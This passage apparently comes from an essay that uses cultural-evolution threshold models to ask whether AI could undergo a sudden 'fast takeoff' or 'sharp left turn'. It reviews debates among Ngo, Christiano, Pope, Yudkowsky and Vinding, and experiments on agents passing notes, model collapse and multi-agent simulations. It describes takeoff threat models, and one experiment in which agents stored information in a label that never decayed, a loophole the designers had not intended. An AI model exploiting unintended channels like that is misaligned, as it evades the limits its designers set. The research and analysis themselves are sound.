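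Boyd and Richerson's barrier to the evolution of copying supports his view, because developers, unlike natural selection, can build an ability before it becomes valuable.

But foresight doesn't remove a threshold if usefulness itself has one. Suppose developers steadily raised p, the chance that one attempt to learn succeeds, from 0.4 to 0.6 in a population with two cultural parents per learner. The share of the population that keeps a skill in the long run would stay at zero until p passed 0.5, and would then climb to 56%. Developers who measured only that share would see no change for the first half of the period and then rapid progress. They would see improvement earlier if they measured how long skills lasted.

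A comment under Ngo's post offers a thought experiment that separates the two possibilities. In it, people breed monkeys for their progress towards a technological civilisation until the monkeys build one. If the monkeys progressed much more smoothly than our ancestors did, the human jump was abrupt because natural selection had done little to favour culture. If their progress was just as abrupt, culture must become much more useful once a species reaches a certain level of ability.

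Ngo considers three explanations for why other animals lack advanced cultural skills such as language and teaching, and gives a rough probability that each is the most important:

- the skills are not very useful to animals with less than human levels of general and social ability (40%);
- natural selection does not directly favour the skills in such animals (45%);
- the skills are too complex for such animals to acquire (15%).

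Ngo cites Lewis and Laland to support the idea that culture becomes useful only at a high level of ability. Raising the chance of copying a skill correctly from 90% to 95% doubles the expected length of a chain of copies, from 10 individuals to 20. But halving the error rate doubles the length at any level of accuracy, so the example shows that each percentage point of accuracy adds more length as copying approaches perfection, not that there is a point at which culture takes off. The calculation also assumes that each learner has a single cultural parent. With two, the same improvement would raise the share of skilled individuals only from 98.8% to 99.7%.

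Christiano's argument best fits the explanation that natural selection doesn't favour cultural skills. Selection might not favour language, for example, because it is useless to a speaker without a listener, and listeners risk being deceived. Ngo replies that altruistic behaviour faces similar obstacles and has evolved anyway, for instance by starting among relatives. He still finds the explanation plausible, because he can imagine chimpanzees acquiring useful cultural skills after a few thousand years of strong artificial selection.

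If the skills were too complex for other animals, they may have depended on abilities that had to evolve first. In that case, AI systems might also acquire some important skills quickly once they have the prerequisites, even if developers have wanted those skills all along.

Readers of the post disagreed about whether a fast takeoff would be more likely if animals could easily evolve culture. If a simple change could make chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, small changes can have very large effects, as in the chimpanzee argument. But natural selection would also have missed that change for millions of years, which is Christiano's point. How easily animals could evolve culture therefore settles the dispute only if developers are about as likely to miss such changes as natural selection was.

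Ngo gives only a 30% chance that AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change. AI researchers, for instance, dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised an early version in *Perceptrons*. Developers also leave most of the details of a modern system to automatic training, and they may not know which abilities to train for or how to specify them. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, because these arguments cover a small part of what matters.

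### Learning that dies with the learner

In another reply to the chimpanzee argument, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) argues that humans advanced rapidly because they stopped losing what each generation learned. A "sharp left turn" is a sudden leap in the abilities of AI systems that some researchers fear would outpace safety methods.

According to Pope, animals learn throughout their lives, but nearly everything they learn is lost when they die. Only genetic change carries over, and it is much slower. He estimates that a brain making two updates a second for 20 years makes about 1.2 billion updates in a generation, while natural selection makes one. If one ten-thousandth of what people learn enters their culture, culture still advances about 100,000 times as fast as genes.

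The estimate shows how much learning was available, but it doesn't explain when a culture starts to accumulate. The one-in-ten-thousand fraction is an assumption, and the calculation leaves out later losses, which can stop growth, as in the growth equation.

Pope argues that AI training has no comparable waste to eliminate. Developers put most of their computing power into one large model, rather than training enormous numbers of separate learners and deleting them, keeping only a slight change to the design. Each leading model also uses several times as much computing power as the last. If each uses ten times as much, all the earlier training runs together come to about 11% of the newest one, so developers would gain little even if they could reuse everything from them.

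Critics object that Pope is wrong about other animals, since parents teach their young, young animals imitate adults, and beavers inherit dams. If passing something on to the next generation were enough, many species should have accumulated culture as humans did. The experiments in which chimpanzees and bumblebees learned skills from trained companions support this objection.

Pope's account can still hold if these channels carry only a limited amount of knowledge. Each generation of chimpanzees would then start with roughly the same small advantage, while each generation of humans could start further ahead than the one before. That distinction is reasonable, but it means that humans were set apart by whatever allowed their stock of knowledge to keep growing, rather than by passing on knowledge at all. The cause could be more accurate copying, language, more teachers, closer cooperation or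 several of these together.

The critics conclude that nobody understands the human case well enough to say that AI has already made an equivalent jump. They are right that this undermines Pope's confidence. It also weakens the chimpanzee argument, since a jump with an unknown cause is poor evidence that another is coming.

Pope thinks a fast takeoff is possible for other reasons. AI systems might contribute to AI research and so help produce better AI researchers. They might also gather new training data, for example by running biology experiments and learning from the results faster than human scientists could. The second process resembles culture because each system's output becomes material for the next to learn from. But Pope expects both to cause a smaller jump than the one in human history, since neither would suddenly release a learning process many times faster than anything before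 it.

### Making better use of human knowledge

AI might also gain suddenly from human culture. A system can train on a library without being able to use everything in it. A doctor who learns how controlled trials work can reread old case reports and see that many of the recommended treatments were never properly tested. Similarly, an AI system that became much better at recognising sound evidence might get more out of nearly everything it had read. It would already have this material, which took people thousands of years to produce.

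Yaman and colleagues' simulation gives this idea some support, because populations benefited more from copied recipes when they could generalise from them. But it compares populations with and without this ability, so it doesn't show whether improving the ability gradually would produce a sudden gain.

There are also reasons to expect a more gradual gain. Early hominins had little culture to learn from, so selection for better ways of learning from it was weak. Developers of language models have had large amounts of human writing from the start and a strong incentive to train their systems to use it well. They can also use one model to select or improve the training material for the next, which would spread the gain over several models. Christiano's argument applies here unless understanding has a threshold of its own.

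### Returns beyond the threshold

Even if a threshold explains human power, small improvements have large effects only near it. With two cultural parents, raising p from 0.48 to 0.53 raises the long-run share of skilled individuals from zero to 21%, but raising p from 0.80 to 0.85 raises it only from 94% to 97%. The human example therefore gives no reason to expect a large effect from a small improvement in AI unless there is evidence that AI systems are near a similar threshold.

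Vinding thinks humans have already crossed the most important thresholds. They went from having no symbolic language to having science, and from having no cumulative technology to having machines. He thinks these steps from zero to one can't be repeated, so AI could extend science and technology but not introduce them.

Yudkowsky replies that every gain happens only once, since nobody can invent the steam engine twice, and that this is no reason to expect new gains to stop. Humans may be only 1% of the way past the communication threshold. They cannot copy a complete skill from one brain to another, but AI systems might be able to duplicate thousands of Einsteins who share their thoughts.

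He also gives the best objection to his own reply, which is that going from no accumulation to a little may matter far more than going from a little to a lot. In response, he suggests that the printing press brought larger gains than speech or writing had, although it only improved an existing ability to share knowledge. This example gives his reply some support, but the effect of the printing press is hard to measure because so much else changed before and during the Industrial Revolution.

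The threshold models can support either side because they differ on when most of the gain from better transmission comes. In Enquist and colleagues' model with two cultural parents, raising p from 0.5 to 0.76 brings a skill to 90% of the population. Perfect learning could add only the last 10%, so most of the gain comes soon after the threshold. In the simple growth equation, most of it comes later. The population just past the threshold grew by 0.1% per step, but without any losses it would grow by 5.1%, or 51 times as fast. A threshold in the human past therefore doesn't show whether most of the benefits of better transmission are also in the past.

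All these models describe populations. An ape that copies slightly better than its companions does not take over the world, and Vinding notes that a human brain also accomplishes little in isolation. He concludes that people who attribute human success to individual brains overestimate the chance of a sudden takeoff in one place. But one company could run thousands of copies of an AI system that learn from one another, so a cultural explanation of human power doesn't by itself rule out a takeoff within a single organisation.

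The models also measure time in generations. The population just past the threshold needed roughly 17,000 years to double its repertoire. If AI systems passed on what they had learned once a day, they would double theirs in less than two years, assuming that each day's exchange added proportionally as much as a human generation does. If it added only as much as people add in a day, AI systems would expand their repertoire no faster than people do.

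## Which quantities AI systems change

AI systems differ from human populations in generation length. They can also copy some of their knowledge perfectly, run in very large numbers and help to design their successors. In the threshold models, these abilities would affect fidelity, population size and the rate of innovation, though often by less than it first appears.

### Copied weights and written notes

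A trained AI model stores what it has learned as weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A computer can copy these without error, so p is effectively 1 for anything stored in them. In Enquist and colleagues' model, a skill can last indefinitely with a single cultural parent only if p is 1.

But the weights contain only what the model learned in training. An AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks by itself, might discover a quirk in a company's software and hold that discovery in its context, the text it can draw on at one time. When the session ends, the discovery is lost unless the agent has written it down or a developer trains a model on it. In Pope's account, an animal's learning is similarly lost at death. Copying weights also doesn't combine what two models have learned separately.

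*Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (Liu, 2026) measured how much agents lose when they leave notes for one another. Liu built 56 small text-based worlds with hidden rules and invented names, so that models could not rely on their training data. In one world, an agent faces two dials, two buttons and four lamps, and has to discover that two of the lamps show how to set the dials. The weakest model reached the goal in 0.6% of attempts when it knew nothing about the rules, and in 95.8% when it had the designer's summary of them, which was at most 300 characters long.

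Liu then gave one agent eight attempts, all of which it remembered, and compared it with a chain of eight agents that made one attempt each. Each agent in the chain received only a 300-character note from the one before. All six models learned less in the chain. Depending on the model, the notes failed to transmit 19–48% of what the single agent gained from its history. After eight agents, the chain reached the level the single agent reached after about four attempts.

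Chains that passed on the full record of earlier attempts did as well as the single agent, so changing agents did no harm in itself. Most of the loss came from writing summaries of summaries. When the writer of each note could read the full record, with notes still limited to 300 characters, the chain recovered 70–82% of the loss on the worlds where the loss was greatest. One model's notes then included 47% of a world's rules, up from 24%. Telling agents to record their evidence or keep a structured list made little difference.

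The threshold models assume that someone makes an invention and others then succeed or fail in copying it, so they leave out the loss of evidence before a discovery. Liu's agents often lost evidence this way. If a rule takes several attempts to work out, each attempt provides only a few clues, and an agent that doesn't yet see the pattern has no reason to put them in its note. The loss was greatest in worlds that an AI model could learn, but not within two attempts. Stronger AI models had the same problem in harder worlds.

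People may lose less in this way. Liu's design follows an experiment by Tessler and colleagues in which chains of eight people left messages about unfamiliar video games and learned about as fast as individuals with unlimited attempts. However, each person in the chains had two attempts, and the games were different, so the comparison is rough.

### Drift along a chain

Chains of language models also tend to shift what they pass on towards certain forms, as cultural attraction theory would predict. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI models passed on ten texts 100 times. Their scores initially differed by up to 4.81 points on a ten-point scale of assertiveness. By the end, the scores differed by at most 0.60, having converged on about 4.4 from above and below.

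If every step removed the same share of the remaining difference, that share would be only about 2%, which would be hard to notice in a single exchange. By the reasoning used for fishing spears, improvements away from the preferred form could, at that rate, build up to almost 50 times one generation's gain before levelling off. Technical skills might not drift the way tone does, but drift in tone can matter too, because a reader at the end of the chain could no longer tell a guess from an established result.

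*The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) warns that telling agents to pass on messages as accurately as possible may make such chains seem more faithful than they would otherwise be. Similarly, children copy more exactly when adults present an action as a convention, so one experiment cannot establish a general level of fidelity for either children or language models.

Training can also form a chain, if developers train each new model on text that the previous one generated. This can cause a loss of variety and accuracy that researchers call "model collapse". *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) connects it to a 2007 proof by Griffiths and Kalish about learners who use the rules of probability to combine their prior expectations with data from the previous learner. In the long run, such a chain's output reflects only the learners' expectations and nothing of what the first learner knew. In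 an experiment from the same year, people learned a relationship between two quantities from one another's answers. Within four generations, their answers had converged on a straight rising line, whatever relationship the chain began with.

Rare knowledge is especially easy to lose. Suppose one document in a thousand mentions a fact, and a developer trains the next model on a thousand documents written by the previous model. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, and later models then have no way to learn it. With 10,000 documents, the chance is less than one in 20,000. Developers can also keep the original documents in the training data, where they serve as a second cultural parent that doesn't change.

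Transmitted information can also degrade less when people have to use it. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* cites research in which invented languages degenerated when people only had to learn and reproduce them, but developed a useful structure when people also had to use them to communicate.

### How many copies count as a population

Developers can run as many copies of an AI model as their computers allow. In the treadmill model, the best of N learners is about β ln N better than the average, but this assumes that their results vary independently. Copies of one AI model have the same weights, so they are likely to share many of their mistakes.

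Suppose that three-quarters of the variance in the results of an AI system's copies comes from causes that affect every copy alike. The copies then differ only half as much as independent learners would, which halves the best copy's advantage over the average. A million copies would be worth no more than a thousand independent learners. The three-quarters figure is assumed, and the copies would be equivalent to more independent learners if they shared less of the variance.

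*In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how alike such copies can be. Earle and colleagues recreated Picbreeder, a website on which people evolved images together from 2008 until about 2016. A user picked an image from a shared archive, chose favourites from randomly altered versions over several rounds, and published the result for others to build on. Earle and colleagues replaced the users with AI agents that could process images as well as text. Each run had 2,000 sessions, with ten agents working at a time.

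In the basic version, every agent had the same model and instructions. The researchers then gave agents different personalities by adding descriptions to their instructions. One agent, for example, was looking for the dry red of terracotta. The table shows the agents' averages over six runs. Higher numbers mean more variety, or a family tree with more evenly developed branches.

| Who chose the images | Visual variety | Variety of subjects | Balance of the family tree |
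|---|---|---|---|
| Agents with identical instructions | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| Agents with 10 personalities | 0.605 | 0.698 | 0.373 |
| Agents with 100 personalities | 0.659 | 0.710 | 0.473 |
| Agents with 1,000 personalities | 0.665 | 0.734 | 0.476 |
| People | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |
| Nobody (random choices) | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |

Agents with identical instructions produced hardly more variety than random choices did. They kept building on the same few images and filled the archive with dozens of near-copies. Agents given 1,000 different personalities came close to the variety of the human archive, so varying the instructions can increase the effective size of a population of copies. But 10–20% of the images in the most diverse archives were noisy patterns that hardly appeared elsewhere, and these may have inflated the variety scores.

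People also took bigger steps than the agents. One human line of images went from a face to an eye, a frog and then a car, while the agents reached a car by way of a car seat and a dashboard. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* (2026), a summary by Sakana AI, one of the organisations behind the study, describes the remaining gap as a difference in the use of lucky accidents. The agents often noticed them but tended to keep refining the same idea, whereas people used them to reach something new. A more capable model may not close this gap, since the newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse in this task than Gemini 2.5 Pro.

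### AI's share of AI research

If AI systems help to build better AI systems, each advance makes further advances easier. In the growth equation, δ represents this effect, γ represents human researchers' own contributions, and λ is the rate at which methods stop being useful, for instance because newer systems no longer need them. Progress can then sustain itself only if δ exceeds λ.

A developer couldn't tell which side of the threshold it was on by measuring the share of its research that AI systems do. Suppose that people contribute one advance per step and that 5% of advances become useless per step (λ = 0.05). If δ is 0.049, the AI share climbs to 98%, yet progress stops at 1,000 advances. If δ is 0.051, progress has no limit, but the AI share is only 34% when there are ten advances to build on. Below the threshold, the share eventually settles at δ/λ, so it can come very close to 100%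 without progress becoming self-sustaining.

The share would also rise if people did less. A developer that publishes such a figure decides for itself what counts as research and who deserves credit, unless outsiders check.

Whether progress is speeding up or slowing down would be more informative. In this equation, net progress slows down as advances accumulate if δ is below λ, and speeds up if δ is above it. To show that δ is above λ, a company would have to show that its progress was accelerating while its staff and computing power stayed the same. In practice, companies expand both, which makes the effect of AI hard to isolate.

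### Artificial populations that build on earlier work

Researchers have let AI agents learn from one another over many generations, but none of the experiments described here shows open-ended growth or a threshold.

*Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook, Lu and colleagues, 2024) provided an early demonstration of accumulation, using agents that learn from rewards (reinforcement learning). The agents had to predict a hidden sequence of digits, visit goals in an unknown order, or find a short route between cities whose positions were partly hidden. Each new agent could watch the best agent of the previous generation, but less and less often over time, so it also had to explore for itself.

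Agents that accumulated learning across generations generally outperformed a single agent with as much experience as all the generations combined. When each generation trained from scratch on the digit task, agents that had learned from just one earlier generation outperformed an agent that had trained five times as long. On the route task, it took two generations to outperform such an agent, and later generations added little.

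Part of the advantage came from starting afresh. A single agent tended to settle too early on a mediocre solution, and resetting part of its network also helped. Novices may have helped Sasaki and Biro's pigeons in a similar way.

Cook and colleagues also varied the accuracy of the demonstrators that taught agents how to learn from others. Accumulation was weaker when the demonstrators made too many mistakes. It was also weaker when they made too few, because agents then relied on them and explored less. This suggests that an intermediate level of accuracy is best, rather than that there is a threshold, although the accuracy of a demonstration differs from the fidelity of copying. The tasks could not have shown open-ended growth because each had a maximum score.

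Later experiments used language models and gave them more freedom. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents on a grid had to find food, could produce offspring and died after at most 100 time steps. They could also leave written notes that outlasted them. In the main version, other agents could read and edit these notes. In a comparison version, agents could write notes but could not see any. Each version had five runs.

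Agents wrote an average of 5.31 notes each when they could read earlier ones and 3.29 when they could not, which suggests that reading notes led agents to write more. Populations lasted an average of 1,671 steps with readable notes and 2,251 without, so the notes did not clearly help agents survive. The researchers think that agents without notes to read had less to process.

The number of notes also doesn't show whether they improved. *TerraLingua* used a separate language model to trace which notes had influenced others. In one line of notes, records of first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to rules for sharing energy and a detailed master plan. This looks like a tall tradition in Borg and colleagues' sense. But language models are trained on many plans and rulebooks, so this one might be within their own zone of latent solutions. As with apes, a better test would be whether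 agents that had never seen the earlier notes could write an equally good plan.

*Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems* (Jones and Hauert, 2026) tested whether traditions could survive when every record decayed. Three agents shared a text store but remembered nothing from one cycle to the next. Letters and digits in the store became corrupted with age, and the system deleted each record after about 16 cycles. Their only instructions were to be curious and creative, to explore, to play and to continue their work. Jones and Hauert tested two combinations of models, running each five times for 100 cycles per run.

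The agents developed ways of managing the store, and their texts remained coherent for longer than any record lasted. An invented name would have needed at least six rewrites to survive from the first cycle to the last. Jones and Hauert interpret this as culture in Sperber's sense, which agents maintain by reconstructing it. However, the label on a record did not decay until the system deleted the record. Agents in two runs found this perfect-fidelity channel and stored much of their information in it.

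These results are more about persistence than growth, because the task didn't require later texts to be better. Jones and Hauert used a single rate of decay in these runs. Their design could test for a threshold if experimenters varied that rate in small steps and measured how long traditions lasted.

The SwarmWorld experiments come closer to technology because the agents' products have to work. Envisioning's *SwarmWorld* (2026) summarises this research by Pal, Wang and Buehler. Hundreds of initially identical agents built devices and wrote programs to control them. A simulator then tested the devices without the agents, under conditions the devices had not been built for. Agents reused technology mostly after observing it, rather than after hearing about it from others.

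The researchers compared agents that shared a world with the best results from agents that searched separately. The agents that shared a world produced a wider and more robust range of technologies, but separate search remained competitive for the single best device. This result falls short of Dean and colleagues' test for cumulative culture, which requires traits that no individual could invent.

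### Limits outside the cultural models

Several things that could limit AI systems play little or no part in the threshold models. One is the difficulty of telling whether a new idea is any good. Cook and colleagues selected the best agent in each generation by its rewards, and SwarmWorld has a simulator to test ideas, but in research there is often no comparable test.

Suppose one in 100 proposed changes is a real improvement, and a check accepts every improvement and 5% of the other changes. Out of 10,000 proposals, it accepts 100 improvements and 495 failures, so only about one in six accepted changes is an improvement. Running more copies of a model would produce more of both, and perfect copying would preserve the failures along with the improvements.

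Computing power also limits growth. In the growth equation, every trait keeps contributing to new ones, however many there are. If computers allow at most ten new traits per step and 5% of existing traits disappear each step, the repertoire stops growing at 200 traits, even when δ exceeds λ. Further growth would require more computers or more efficient use of them. Developers also have to divide their computing power between running existing models and training new ones.

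Physical experiments can slow progress too. If a project takes 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for laboratory results, making the thinking 100 times as fast shortens the project from 100 days to about 21. Running several experiments at once can help, but not when each depends on the result of the last. Experimental delay matters less in mathematics and much of software development than in biology.

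AI systems also start with much of human culture, an advantage our ancestors lacked. When traits combine in pairs, a population that starts with enough traits can keep accumulating more where it would otherwise stop. AI systems might therefore start beyond a threshold that early humans took a very long time to reach.

People also have the knowledge that AI systems inherit, so inheriting it doesn't by itself make AI systems progress faster than people do. Whether they progress faster depends on what they add to that knowledge and how much of those additions they keep. When an agent discovers something new in a session, other agents can use it only if it reaches them through a record, a note or further training.
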